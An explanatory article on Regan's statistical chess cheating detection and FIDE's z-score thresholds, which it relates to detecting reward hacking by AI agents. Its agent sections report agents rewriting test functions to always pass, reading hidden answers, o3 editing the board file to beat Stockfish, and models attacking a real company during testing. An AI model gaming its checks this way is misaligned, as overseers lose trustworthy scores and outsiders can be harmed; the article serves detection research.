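# Statistical cheating detection in chess and its use against reward hacking by AI agents

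## Cheating in chess and reward hacking in AI agents

Statistical cheating detection in chess uses the moves of a game to judge whether a player had help from a computer. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans for about two decades, and an ordinary phone can run one. Even when nobody sees the phone, a federation or an online platform can compare the recorded moves with those an honest player of the same strength would probably have chosen.

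AI researchers face a similar problem. An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps with little supervision, and some agents get a passing score without accomplishing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, an agent assigned to repair software may alter the test that decides whether the repair worked. Chess officials have spent years working out how much a set of moves can prove, how often such evidence wrongly implicates a player, and which kinds of cheating it misses. Some of that experience could help people who examine agents, though how much depends on the details of both cases.

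### Engines, ratings and what help does to the moves

A chess engine is a program that scores positions and recommends moves. Most engines search through the legal moves, the replies to each, and the replies to those, then score the positions at the end of these lines. They recommend a move by assuming that each side plays what is best for itself. Engines usually give scores in pawns, so +1.00 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn.

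Centipawn loss uses those scores to measure accuracy. It is how much worse the played move scores than the engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. If the engine scores the position at +0.80 after its best move and at +0.50 after the move played, the player has lost 30 centipawns. A low average over a game means accurate play.

The Elo rating measures a player's strength, and federations estimate it from past results. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Under the usual formula, a player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points therefore predicts about three points from every four games. Engines can also play at a chosen rating. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) describes the popular free engine Stockfish as equal to a human just past the beginner's stage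 when set to 1500, and as stronger than the world champion at its maximum of 3190.

Help from a phone leaves traces because of that gap in strength, since an engine finds moves all game that a club player would overlook. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, an article for tournament arbiters, Regan gives figures for ordinary play. A player rated near 2100 plays Stockfish's top move about 50% of the time. Between ratings of 1400 and 2800, nearly the whole range from casual tournament player to world elite, the share rises only from 39% to 61%. The difference is small partly because some positions have an obvious best move that almost anyone finds. If a fifth of positions are like that, Regan estimates, the share on the remaining ones runs from almost 25% to slightly over 50%.

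A single excellent move does not prove cheating, since even a weak player agrees with the engine about 40% of the time. But it would be strange for a player rated 1400 to agree with it 61% of the time over a long series of moves. Detection methods often rely heavily on many strong moves that are hard to find, as Keren points out, so real cheats try to take only a few moves from the engine.

### A coin tossed 100 times

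Regan uses coin tosses to explain how to judge whether a result is strange enough to be suspicious. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the expected number of heads is 50. The standard deviation, which measures how far results scatter around their mean, is √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. Roughly seven in ten sets of 100 tosses produce between 45 and 55 heads, and the frequencies of the possible totals form a bell curve. The z-score of a result is its distance from the expected value in standard deviations, so 60 heads has a z-score of 2 and 65 heads has a z-score of 3.

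A statistical test starts from an honest model, the probability distribution of results expected when nobody cheats. Statisticians call this assumption the null hypothesis. For the coin, the honest model is a fair coin with independent tosses. In chess, it is fair play by someone of the player's rating, and agreement with the engine takes the place of heads. The tester then picks a threshold and flags every result beyond it.

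Suppose the threshold is 60 heads. A fair coin reaches it in 2.8% of runs, and this is the test's false-positive rate, the share of honest cases that it flags. Its power is the probability of flagging a real cheat, and that depends on the cheat. A weighted coin that lands heads 60% of the time reaches the threshold in 54% of runs, so the test misses nearly half of such coins. With a threshold of 65 the false-positive rate falls to 0.18%, about one run in 570, but the power falls to 18%. (The bell curve, which is only an approximation to the coin, gives one in 750, the figure that Regan quotes. Approximations of this kind are least accurate far from the mean, which is where accusations arise.)

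A small, steady advantage is easier to detect with more data. In 400 tosses, a fair coin averages 200 heads with a standard deviation of 10, while the weighted coin averages 240. A z-score threshold of 3 now catches about 86% of weighted coins, up from 18% in the shorter series, with nearly the same false-positive rate.

To work out how likely it is that a flagged coin is weighted, the tester also needs the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which cheating occurs. If 100 of 10,000 coins are weighted, a threshold of 60 heads flags about 54 weighted coins and 281 fair ones, so only 16% of the flags are correct. This percentage is called the positive predictive value. A threshold of 65 heads raises it to about half but misses 82 of the 100 weighted coins. Base rates in chess vary widely with the setting. Regan estimates that between one in 10,000 and one in 5,000 players cheat in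 person, and about one in 50 online.

A high z-score is evidence against the statistical model of honest play, but that model can be wrong for reasons other than cheating. The chance of matching the engine's move varies by position, so a player who faces many forced recaptures will agree with the engine more often than their rating suggests. Serious chess tests therefore use a move-prediction model that gives every move in every position its own probability.

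### Agents, verifiers and reward

The agents are built on large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and return text. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how an ordinary program, called the harness, turns a model that can't act by itself into an agent. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as commands for reading a file or running a program. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the history and queries the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. The recorded sequence of actions and observations in one attempt is called a trajectory.

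A typical coding task gives the agent a software project as it stood before someone fixed a known bug, along with a description of the bug. Hidden tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. A verifier, the program or model that decides whether an attempt passes, runs these tests on the agent's work. In an evaluation, the verdicts add up to a published score. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, each verdict becomes a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. No human has to judge the attempts, so developers can use this method on huge numbers of them. However, if an agent passes the tests with a trick, training reinforces the trick exactly as it would a real repair.

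Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) illustrate reward hacking in *RH-Detect* with the number puzzle Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. If the numbers are 2, 5 and 9 and the target is 47, an honest agent writes 9 × 5 + 2 into its solution file, and a function named verify() confirms the answer. But the agent also has access to the test file, so it can get the same verdict by writing anything as its solution and replacing verify() with a check that always passes.

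The second attempt is environment tampering, the kind of reward hacking that alters the tests, grader, files or settings that decide the score. Lengthening a time limit so that a slow program passes is another example. Other reward hacking does not alter the grader. In another case that Quan and colleagues list, an agent playing the word game Wordle reads the answer from a file and then makes up plausible guesses leading up to it. NIST, the US standards agency, calls solving an evaluation task with information that the evaluators did not intend to supply "solution contamination". This is the kind of reward hacking most similar to a chess player getting moves from a phone, because the agent gives a correct answer that it got from an illegitimate source.

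AI agents have cheated at chess, but by different methods from human players. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the research group Palisade told language models to win against Stockfish. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, never won by normal play but did win by editing the file that stored the board.

Current agents still cheat, on tasks that people care about more than chess. In November 2026, Gui found that nearly every model tested searched for existing answers to hard coding problems, in an environment that Gui had sealed so that there were none to find. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the share of runs with cheating on ordinary tasks ranges from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, among the 20 models whose cheating Gray Swan's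 *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares. Cheating can also harm outsiders. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI models attacked a real company, Hugging Face, when given a hacking challenge in a pre-release test.

### Inferring the route from the result

A typical verifier checks the finished work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that running the tests can show that a repair passes them, but not that the agent produced it by legitimate engineering. Similarly, a chess score sheet shows the moves and the result, but not where the moves came from. In both fields, the examiner has to infer from a suspiciously good result that it was obtained illegitimately. *The Verification Horizon* calls a wrongly passed attempt a false positive, whereas in cheating detection the term means an honest case that was flagged.

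METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how unusually high scores can help find reward hacking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for anomalously high scores among o3's attempts at a set of research tasks and read those attempts by hand. In three families of tasks, some of the high scores came from reward hacking. METR then read every attempt in those three families and found far more cases, so the high scores had helped locate reward hacking but were a poor guide to how common it was.

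Suspicious results can also have innocent explanations. Regan writes that when a chess player beats a series of opponents rated 300 points higher, the records often show that the opponents made more mistakes than usual. An agent's high score can likewise come from an easy task or from real ability. One way to distinguish these cases from reward hacking is to block the illegitimate route and measure again. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, did this on a coding benchmark by removing the later history of the benchmark's projects and restricting internet access, and Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The drop is strong evidence that some of the passes relied on leaked answers, but it doesn't reveal which ones, and restricting internet access may also have removed some legitimate help.

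### Where chess and agents differ

People who test a chess player's moves usually know little about what the player did between them. An agent's trajectory shows much more of what the agent did. Gui's records contain the commands, their outputs and the model's written reasoning, so the replacement of verify() would appear in plain text. A monitor, a separate detector that scores trajectories for signs of reward hacking, can therefore look for the act itself as well as for an improbable result.

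But an action that is easy to read can still be hard to judge. Programmers routinely list a project's full history, which can also expose the future repair; Gui counts this as honest work. A model may also reproduce a repair memorised during training, in which case no command shows where the answer came from. Gui accepts this as honest too, much as chess accepts memorised openings. Regan's screening leaves out many of those openings by starting at turn 9 by default. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human readers and language-model judges can both be unreliable.

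In chess, the examiner knows in advance that illegitimate help almost always comes from a strong engine, and can run one on the same positions and count how often the player's moves match its choices. Reward hacking by agents takes more varied forms. An agent may delete tests, write a program that recognises the test inputs, or make the program exit early with a signal of success. When Gui's agents found no future repair in the visible project history, some searched the raw storage underneath, and then the rest of the disk. A detector designed for one of these methods may have no power against another, and Efroni writes of "unknown unknown" exploits that nobody anticipated. Leaked answers are a partial exception, because an examiner who has the original repair can compare it with the agent's.

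Because chess players can be identified across games, a federation can pool evidence from many games and compare it with a player's rating from earlier play. Pooling makes cheating easier to detect, just as a biased coin is easier to detect with 400 tosses than with 100. A finished AI model has one advantage over a chess player, which is that an evaluator can run it on the same task as many times as the budget allows. These repeated runs can be used to estimate how often the model cheats, but not to determine whether it passed honestly on a particular run. During training, each update changes the model, so runs from before and after an update come from different models.

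Agents' attempts are also not always independent of each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256 and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If agents share their work, a hundred cheating attempts may all be copied from one, and a standard deviation that assumes independence will be too small.

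The international chess federation FIDE banned the grandmaster Igor Rausis for six years for cheating. A similar ban on an innocent player would be a grave injustice, so chess tests need very low false-positive rates, even if they miss more cheaters as a result. A wrong flag on an AI agent's attempt may only take up a few minutes of a reviewer's time or lead to one discarded result, but the number of attempts is far larger. Of the six language models that Quan and colleagues tried as detectors, the one with the fewest false alarms still flagged 2.2% of honest cases, and the one with the most flagged 35%. At 2.2%, a million honest attempts would produce 22,000 wrong flags. If the developer penalizes every flagged attempt during training, the model loses reward for honest solutions and learns to avoid good methods.

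## Predicting an honest player's moves

FIDE relies on a model by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. The model gives every legal move a probability based on the position and the player's rating. Time reports that FIDE pays Regan to monitor tournaments, and that he has analysed more than a million games with his software since 2020. FIDE's regulations require a quick screening and a full test but do not name his software. Regan designed a program for each.

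### From engine scores to probabilities

In the full test, an engine first scores every legal move in a position, except hopeless ones that it stops examining early. The test needs scores for the alternatives because players find the best move more easily when it is much better than the others. If five moves are almost equally good and the rest are much worse, each of the five should have about a 20% chance of being played (Regan and Haworth, 2011, *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*).

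Each move then gets a deficit d, which is its centipawn loss expressed in pawns. Players make larger errors when one side is already well ahead, as Regan and Haworth found in more than 150,000 games, so they shrink the deficits in such positions. On their scale, a slip from +0.50 to 0.00 has a deficit of ln(1.5), or 0.41, while a slip from +2.50 to +2.00 has a deficit of ln(3.5/3), or 0.15.

The basic form of the model turns deficits into probabilities with two numbers that describe the player:

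p_i = p_1 · exp(−(d_i/s)^c)

Here p_1 is the probability of the best move and p_i that of the i-th best, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The parameter s is the player's sensitivity. A move whose deficit equals s is exp(−1), or about 37%, as likely as the best move, so a player with a low s notices small differences. The parameter c is the player's consistency. A higher c makes moves with deficits well above s much less likely, so a player with a high c seldom blunders. In *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (2024), Regan associates low s with the former world champion Anatoly Karpov, who was skilled at using small advantages, and high c with Mikhail Tal, another former champion, who excelled in chaotic tactical positions.

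With c = 1, this is a standard economic model of choice. Economists have used it to predict how people travel to downtown San Francisco, given the time and cost of each way of getting there. But it fits chess poorly. When Regan adjusts it to training games, it grossly underestimates how often players choose the second- and third-best moves. He noticed the failure in 2008, according to the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), the notes for his graduate seminar, and since 2011 he has used a double-logarithmic form:

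p_i = p_1^E_i, where E_i = exp((d_i/s)^c)

The best move has a deficit of 0, so its exponent is 1. Every worse move has an exponent above 1, which makes its probability smaller. Taking logarithms twice gives ln ln(1/p_i) − ln ln(1/p_1) = (d_i/s)^c, hence the name.

In the basic form, a move with a given deficit always has the same fraction of the best move's probability. In the double-logarithmic form, that fraction also depends on how probable the best move is. For example, if a move's exponent is 2, its probability is the square of the best move's. When the best move has a probability of 50%, the worse move has 25%, which is half as much. When many good alternatives reduce the best move to 20%, the worse move has 4%, a fifth as much. Regan has no theory of why people should choose this way. He uses the formula because its predictions for second- and third-best moves come close to how often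 players choose them.

A made-up position with four legal moves illustrates the calculation. The example uses the parameters Regan and Haworth fitted to players rated 2700 and 1600. A computer finds the value of p_1 that makes the four probabilities add up to 1.

| Engine's score for the move | Probability at 2700 | Probability at 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 67% | 58% |
| −0.10 | 31% | 30% |
| −0.50 | 1.9% | 9% |
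| −1.00 | 0.03% | 3% |

Both players choose the slightly inferior move about 30% of the time, but the weaker player chooses the worst move, a serious error, about a hundred times as often as the stronger player.

These equations still make two false predictions, which the seminar notes point out. Moves with equal scores get equal probabilities, although players favour the one that the engine lists first, and the best move is always the most likely one, although players fall into traps. Since 2019 Regan has reduced both errors by using scores from earlier stages of the engine's search. An engine searches a few moves ahead, then further, revising its scores each time. A move that scores well at first and badly later is likely to tempt a human. With this addition, the model predicts an inferior move as most likely in 10–20% of positions, and its top prediction is right 2–3 percentage points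 more often. An earlier version gave each player a third parameter for such temptations that could vary freely, but the fits for individual players were unstable, and Regan now tightly limits the parameter's influence.

### Fitting the parameters to a rating

To find the s and c of a typical player at some rating, Regan collects games in which both players had nearly that rating. He then adjusts s and c until the predicted number of matches with the engine's first choice equals the actual number over the whole collection, and the predicted average deficit of the moves played equals the actual average. These two conditions normally determine both parameters. On the training games, an honest player's expected excess of matches over the prediction is then zero by construction.

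Regan and Haworth used a more complicated fitting method in 2011, with games from 2006–2009 and an engine called Rybka 3. They left out the first eight turns of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. Some of their results were:

| Rating | s | c | Predicted matches | Actual matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2% | 56.3% |
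| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| 2100 | 0.130 | 0.471 | 48.2% | 47.7% |
| 1900 | 0.153 | 0.457 | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0% | 42.9% |

The parameters change steadily with rating, which supports the idea that they measure skill. The predicted match rates are up to 1.5 points too high for the weaker players. This error protects honest players by making their actual matches look less remarkable.

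Regan later trained the model on in-person games from 2010 to 2019, at intervals of 25 rating points from 1025 to 2825. In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (2025), he reports that he is retraining it for FIDE's new rating range, which starts at 1400.

When Regan tests a player, he looks up s and c from the player's rating instead of fitting them to the suspicious games. If he fitted them to those games, their values would reflect the player's unusual accuracy as if it were ordinary skill, and the test would not detect it.

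### The Intrinsic Performance Rating

Fitting s and c to a particular player's games is still useful for measuring how well the player performed. The result is the Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR), an Elo rating estimated from the quality of the moves without regard to who won. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, obtains it in three steps:

1. Find the s and c that best describe the player's moves in the chosen games.
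2. Calculate the average deficit that a player with this s and c would have on a fixed set of reference positions.
3. Convert that average into a rating with the formula IPR = 3571 − 15,413 × average deficit.

For example, an average deficit of 0.0689 gives an IPR of about 2509, and a player who made no errors would get 3571. These constants are specific to Rybka 3 and a reference set of world championship games. Regan now uses a different set of 150 games, according to the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 9+*.

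Using the reference set in effect judges every player on the same positions. Converting the player's actual average deficit would be simpler, but unusually easy or hard games could skew the result.

An IPR can be very imprecise when it is based on few moves. Karpov and Tal, rated 2705 and 2615, shared first place in a tournament in Montreal in 1979. Karpov's IPR for the tournament is 2625 ± 155 and Tal's is 2730 ± 185, so their 18 games each do not establish who played better. In the 2012 compendium, 133 moves by the Victorian amateur Augustus Mongredien yield an IPR of 1194 with a 95% range from 302 to 2086. For 51,962 moves from elite tournaments, the range is only 2721–2762. An IPR can describe how strong a suspicious performance was, but a z-score is needed to judge how improbable it was.

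### Counting matches

Regan compares an honest player's choice to the roll of a 1,000-sided die on which each legal move occupies a number of faces proportional to its probability. Let r_t be the probability that the die shows the engine's first choice in position t. Score a match as 1 and any other move as 0. The expected score for that position is r_t. Its variance, the average squared distance from the expected value, is

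r_t(1 − r_t)² + (1 − r_t)r_t² = r_t(1 − r_t).

The expected number of matches over many positions is the sum of the r_t. If the choices are independent, the variances add up in the same way, and the standard deviation is the square root of their sum. The z-score is therefore

z = (matches − Σ r_t) / √(Σ r_t(1 − r_t)).

The coin is the special case in which every r_t is ½. In chess the probabilities vary from position to position, but the total number of matches still follows the bell curve closely if there are enough positions. The formula ignores the order of the matches, so ten matches in a row count the same as ten scattered through the games.

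A nine-round tournament provides roughly 200 positions. Suppose a player matches the engine in 125 of them. If r_t is 0.5 in every position, the expected number of matches is 100, the variance is 200 × 0.25 = 50, and the standard deviation is 7.07. The z-score is (125 − 100)/7.07, or about 3.5, which an honest player would reach about once in 5,000 tournaments.

Now suppose that 40 of the positions contained an obvious recapture or similarly easy move, which an honest player of this rating would find 85% of the time. In the other 160, the probability is 46.25%. The expected number of matches rises to 34 + 74 = 108. The variance falls to about 45, because more predictable choices add less variance. The same 125 matches now give a z-score of 17/6.71, or about 2.5. An honest player would reach that score about once in 175 tournaments, almost 30 times as often as in the earlier calculation, so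 the same moves are much weaker evidence of cheating.

This effect occurred at the tournament in Montreal. In *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (2013), Regan reports that Tal matched the engine on 61.6% of moves, the most of any player, while Karpov matched it on 49.9%, the least. The model predicted 56.8% for Tal and 51.0% for Karpov from the positions each faced. So the positions account for about half of the gap between the two winners. A flat rule such as "70% matches means cheating" would mostly punish people for playing forcing chess. The grandmaster Le Quang Liem matched 69.1% in a 2012 tournament but scored only 3½ out of 9.

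Regan's full test calculates two more z-scores. For one, a move also counts as a match if the engine scores it as equal to its first choice, which matters because 8–10% of positions have several best moves. The other compares the average deficit of the player's moves with the predicted average. This can expose a cheater who often plays the engine's second choice to avoid matching its first, since the second choice is usually almost as good and so keeps the average deficit low.

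### Moves that depend on each other

The formula assumes that a player's choices are independent, but chess players make plans that span several moves. A player may match the engine on three moves in a row after finding the right plan, or miss three in a row after misjudging the position. Such clusters leave the expected number of matches unchanged but make very high and very low totals more common. The true variance contains an extra term for each pair of related moves, so the formula's standard deviation is too small and its z-scores are too far from zero.

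Regan removes opening moves that players copy from earlier games, then enlarges the standard deviation by a factor that depends on the player's rating, instead of estimating a separate term for each pair of moves. He argues that the dependence is mostly between neighbouring moves and fades quickly within a game. According to his *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022), the effect lowers the z-score by 10–15%.

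The correction lowers the z-score of 3.54 in the first version of the example to between 3.0 and 3.2, because the 200 moves carry only as much information as 145 to 162 independent ones. The chance of an honest player scoring that high rises from one in 5,000 to between one in 1,400 and one in 750. A test without the correction would therefore accuse several times as many innocent players as its stated error rate implies.

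### Screening and the full test

The full test takes hours of computing per game, which is too slow for every player in a large tournament. The screening test uses a much shorter engine search. It records how often each player matched the engine's first choice and the player's average deficit, then compares these figures with those typical of the player's rating. The reports can be ready within an hour of the end of play.

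The result is the Raw Outlier Index, which uses the scale of 100 coin tosses. An honest player's expected index is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. An index of 63 corresponds to a z-score of 2.6, but the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 8* explains that Regan deliberately avoids writing it that way because the index doesn't account for how difficult the player's games were. The screening test uses only the average match rate for each rating, so it can't show whether the player in the worked example should have made 100 matches or 108. It would give the player an index of about 68, and only the full test, which uses probabilities for each position, would bring the z-score down to 2.5.

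Regan writes that when a high screening score leads to a full test, the most common result is that the player's positions were more forcing or clear-cut than usual. Scores that began above 65 often return to the normal range, so he thinks only the full test can support a statistical judgment. Extreme screening scores also arise by chance among the many players he screens. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s had a screening score of 75, five standard deviations above average, but earned four points out of nine.

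The screening test is still useful for checking human suspicions. A losing player who checks the game with an engine at home may count a match whenever the opponent's move appears at any point in the search, or may pick out the stretch that looks most suspicious. By default, the screening program runs the same search on every move between the opening and turn 60. If the index is below 60, officials may dismiss the complaint unless there is other evidence.

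### Tests on "Frankenstein" players

High z-scores should be as rare among honest players as the bell curve predicts. To check this, Regan builds artificial competitors, which he calls "Frankenstein" players, by drawing games at random from the training games for one rating level. He runs the full test on each and compares the z-scores with the bell curve. If too many are high, the standard deviation is too small, and he enlarges it. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (2024), Regan reports millions of such trials across all rating levels, mostly with sets of 4, 9 or 16 games.

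These trials are good evidence that the arithmetic works for real people's moves, even though moves within a game depend on one another. They are weaker evidence about individuals, because a Frankenstein player's games come from many people, some underrated and some overrated, so the errors in their ratings tend to cancel out. They don't cancel out for a single underrated player, who is underrated in every game. Regan also used the same kind of trial both to choose the correction for dependence and to check it, so the agreement with the bell curve is partly a result of that choice.

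The trials also don't measure the test's power to catch cheaters, since a test that gave everyone a z-score of 0 would raise no false alarms but catch nobody. Regan says he has accepted some loss of power in exchange for a model that he can explain and that doesn't break down in unfamiliar conditions the way neural networks sometimes do.

### Where the model is weak

The test misses most cheating when it covers few moves, even if the bell curve is a valid approximation. Regan is comfortable applying the bell curve to 50 moves and prefers 100 for screening. But if r_t is 0.5 throughout, a player needs 36 matches in 50 moves (72%) to reach a z-score of 3 before the correction for dependence. Over 200 moves, the player needs 122 matches (61%).

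Analyzing more games does not correct for a wrong rating. Between ratings of 2000 and 2800, the expected match rate rises by about 1.5 percentage points per 100 rating points. An honest player who is 200 points better than their rating should therefore make about six extra matches in 200 moves, which raises the z-score by 0.85. Over 300 online games with 30 relevant moves each, the same player should make 270 extra matches with a standard deviation of about 47, so the z-score would be 5.7 without any cheating. The z-score rises because the excess grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Regan has warned of this problem for players who enter the same weekly online event for months, since his trials covered at most 16 games.

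Children and teenagers are the most likely to have outdated ratings. The problem became severe during the pandemic, when official ratings stood still while young players improved online. In late 2020 Regan began adding points based on age and the number of months since the last reliable rating. Teenagers get 15 points a month, or 180 a year, with smaller gains above 2000. Players with adjusted ratings often make up more than half the field in large open tournaments. Regan describes this as running a more accurate rating system "from the back of an envelope", and reports that the formula worked well for years with small revisions.

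Regan can check such estimates by measuring the IPR of a whole group. If a hundred teenagers all play 150 points above their official ratings, outdated ratings are a far better explanation than cheating by all of them. The check works less well for an exceptional teenager, who may improve much faster than the group. The verdict on that player can depend on how many points Regan chooses to add to the official rating.

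Regan also finds ratings a less reliable guide to s and c below 1250 and above 2575. The upper range includes most of the players whose cases make headlines. He lowers the expected strength by about 240 points for a typical rapid game and 575 for a blitz game of about five minutes a side. The University at Buffalo seminar's list of open questions includes whether a model trained directly on blitz would behave differently.

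The choice of engine matters because two strong engines often choose different moves, and one engine's choice may change as it searches further. Regan calibrates the model separately for every engine and version, as the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 4B* describes. He also limits the search by the number of positions examined, so a faster computer does not change the result. The engine examines up to 50 million positions per move for screening and up to 900 million for the full test. In principle he could use a model built with one engine to measure agreement with another, but that would need its own validation. If a cheater uses a different program from the tester's, some copied moves will not count as matches, although their low average deficit may still stand out.

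Perhaps the most serious weakness is that the model does not fully capture how hard a position is for a human. Regan's 2025 lecture includes a test of players rated between 2000 and 2200 at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship. On moves they made within 10 seconds, their IPR was 3235 ± 90, far above the world champion's level. On moves that took them 10 to 15 minutes, it was 1235 ± 170. They probably moved quickly when the right move was obvious and slowly when they were in trouble. A model that measured difficulty correctly would have given an IPR near 2100 both times. An accuser who selected only a player's quick moves could make an honest player appear to be using an engine. The effect should largely average out over whole games, but a player who happens to face many positions that humans find easy will still get too high a z-score. Regan has listed better measures of difficulty and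 the use of move times as future work, though many tournaments do not record the times.

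## Thresholds, base rates and the number of players tested

FIDE's current rules set the z-score threshold for punishing a player at 5.00 for over-the-board (in-person) games and 4.25 for online games. Many scientists treat a score of about 2 as significant, but FIDE needs much stricter thresholds because cheating is rare and tournaments produce a huge number of performances to test.

### FIDE's rules

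FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2018) set no statistical threshold for cheating. They required investigators to consider statistics along with physical and observational evidence, and to reach "comfortable satisfaction" that the player had cheated. This standard of proof from sports law is stricter than a balance of probability but weaker than proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *Littlewood's Law* (2013), an essay on rare events, Regan had proposed a z-score threshold of 5.00, the level at which physicists announce a discovery, and thought that 4.75 or 4.50 might also be enough.

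FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2020), a proposal to that year's congress, would have allowed officials to presume cheating at a z-score of 4.25 or higher. The player could rebut the presumption by proving that fair play was more likely than not. In all other cases, the Fair Play Commission, which investigates cheating for FIDE, would have had to prove cheating to a stricter standard than that.

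FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2022) kept the threshold at 4.25 for online chess and raised it to 5.00 for over-the-board chess. They also allowed officials to use a score of 2.50 or higher to support other evidence. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) replaced them on 18 November 2024 and kept all three figures. Both versions presume cheating when a player's score is above the "official Z-score threshold", but both also call the figures "proposed". The 2024 figures still apply in late 2026. A FIDE ethics chamber relied on the 2024 regulations in *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026), and the Council decisions that FIDE (2026) has published up to 24 November do not amend them.

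The thresholds apply to a single score that combines the three z-scores from Regan's full test. FIDE has approved only his method, but the rules allow for others whose results fit the same scale.

A score above the threshold reverses the burden of proof, so if the Fair Play Commission starts disciplinary proceedings, the player has to show their innocence. The 2024 regulations don't specify how convincing the player's case must be, and refer to FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Code for the burden and standard of proof. An obvious defence is that the player's rating was out of date.

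Below the threshold there is no presumption, so the commission has to make its case with other evidence. The standard of proof is still comfortable satisfaction, which FIDE equates with 99% to 99.9% confidence for chess. FIDE's appeal chamber applied this standard in August 2025 in a decision reprinted in Chessdom's *Three-year worldwide ban for Kirill Shevchenko, Grandmaster title is revoked* (2025).

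In an ordinary case, a panel of up to three commission members investigates, and the commission then votes on whether to send the case to the separate Ethics and Disciplinary Commission for judgment. Cases of presumed cheating follow a fast-track procedure.

### From a z-score to the odds of cheating

An honest player gets a z-score of 4 or more about once in 31,574 performances. The odds that a player with such a score cheated also depend on how many cheats there were to begin with, as with the weighted coins, so they are not necessarily 31,574 to 1.

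Bayes' rule makes the connection. Let b be the base rate of cheating, w the power of the test and a its false-positive rate. Out of all players, a share b·w are cheats whom the test flags, and a share (1 − b)·a are honest players whom it flags. The odds that a flagged player cheated are therefore

b·w / ((1 − b)·a).

Regan estimates that between one in 10,000 and one in 5,000 players cheat in in-person play. At the lower rate, a million players would include 100 cheats and 999,900 honest players, and about 32 of the honest players would reach a z-score of 4. Even if every cheat also reached it, the odds that a player with such a score had cheated would be only about 3 to 1, a positive predictive value of 76%. Online, where Regan estimates that one player in 50 cheats, a million players would include 20,000 cheats. About 31 of the 980,000 honest players would reach 4, so the odds would be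 at most about 644 to 1.

Real tests miss many cheats, which lowers both figures. In the earlier example of 200 positions with a 50% chance of a match in each, a z-score of 4 requires 129 matches, before the correction for dependent moves. A cheat who copies the engine on 57 of the 200 moves gets there half the time. One who copies it on 40 moves gets there about 9% of the time. The odds fall in proportion to the power:

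| Power at z = 4 | One cheat in 10,000 | One cheat in 5,000 | One cheat in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 | 644 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.6 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 322 to 1 |
| 10% | 1 to 3.2 | 1 to 1.6 | 64 to 1 |

With 10% power, a player flagged in over-the-board chess is more likely to be honest than cheating. Power here means the average over all the cheaters included in the base rate. If they include people who look up one move per game, that average may be very low.

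Regan does the same calculation for a medical test that is 99.9% accurate. Among 10,000 people, it raises about ten false alarms. The same group would include one real case of a cancer that affects one person in 10,000, or 100 real cases of Covid if 1% of people had it. In the Covid example, the odds that a positive result is correct are therefore about 10 to 1. A threshold of z = 4 makes false alarms about 30 times rarer, which raises those odds to about 300 to 1. Regan uses this figure for online chess but adds that the true base rate is closer to 2%, which would double the odds and bring them near the 644 to 1 above. His examples assume that the test catches every real case.

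These calculations show why FIDE needs different thresholds for the two settings. An honest player reaches 4.25 about once in 94,000 performances. Online, if one player in 50 cheats, the odds that a player who reaches 4.25 cheated are at most 1,900 to 1, or 950 to 1 if only half of cheats reach it. FIDE puts these odds at about 1,000 to 1. Over the board, the same threshold would give odds of at most 9 to 1, or 90% confidence, below the 99% that FIDE wants. An honest player reaches 5.00 only about once in 3.5 million performances, so using that threshold over the board raises the odds to as much as 350 to 1.

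The evidence against a player who only just reaches the threshold is weaker, because the odds above describe everyone at or beyond it. Cheats who pass 5.00 may go far past it, while nearly all of the few honest players who pass it will be close to it. Suppose that cheats' scores follow a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1. A score of exactly 5.00 is then about 270,000 times as likely for a cheat as for an honest player. If one player in 10,000 cheats, the odds of guilt are 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. That is below FIDE's range for comfortable satisfaction, so a panel would have good reason to look for further evidence even though the rules already presume guilt.

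The base rates themselves are uncertain. FIDE bases its thresholds on the observed rate of cheating, which leaves out cheats whom nobody caught.

### Honest outliers among many players

*Littlewood's Law* takes its title from the mathematician John Littlewood, who defined a miracle as an event with odds of a million to one against it and argued that everyone witnesses about one a month. A person who notices something every second for 15 hours a day notices about 1.6 million things in 30 days, so a million-to-one event among them should not be surprising.

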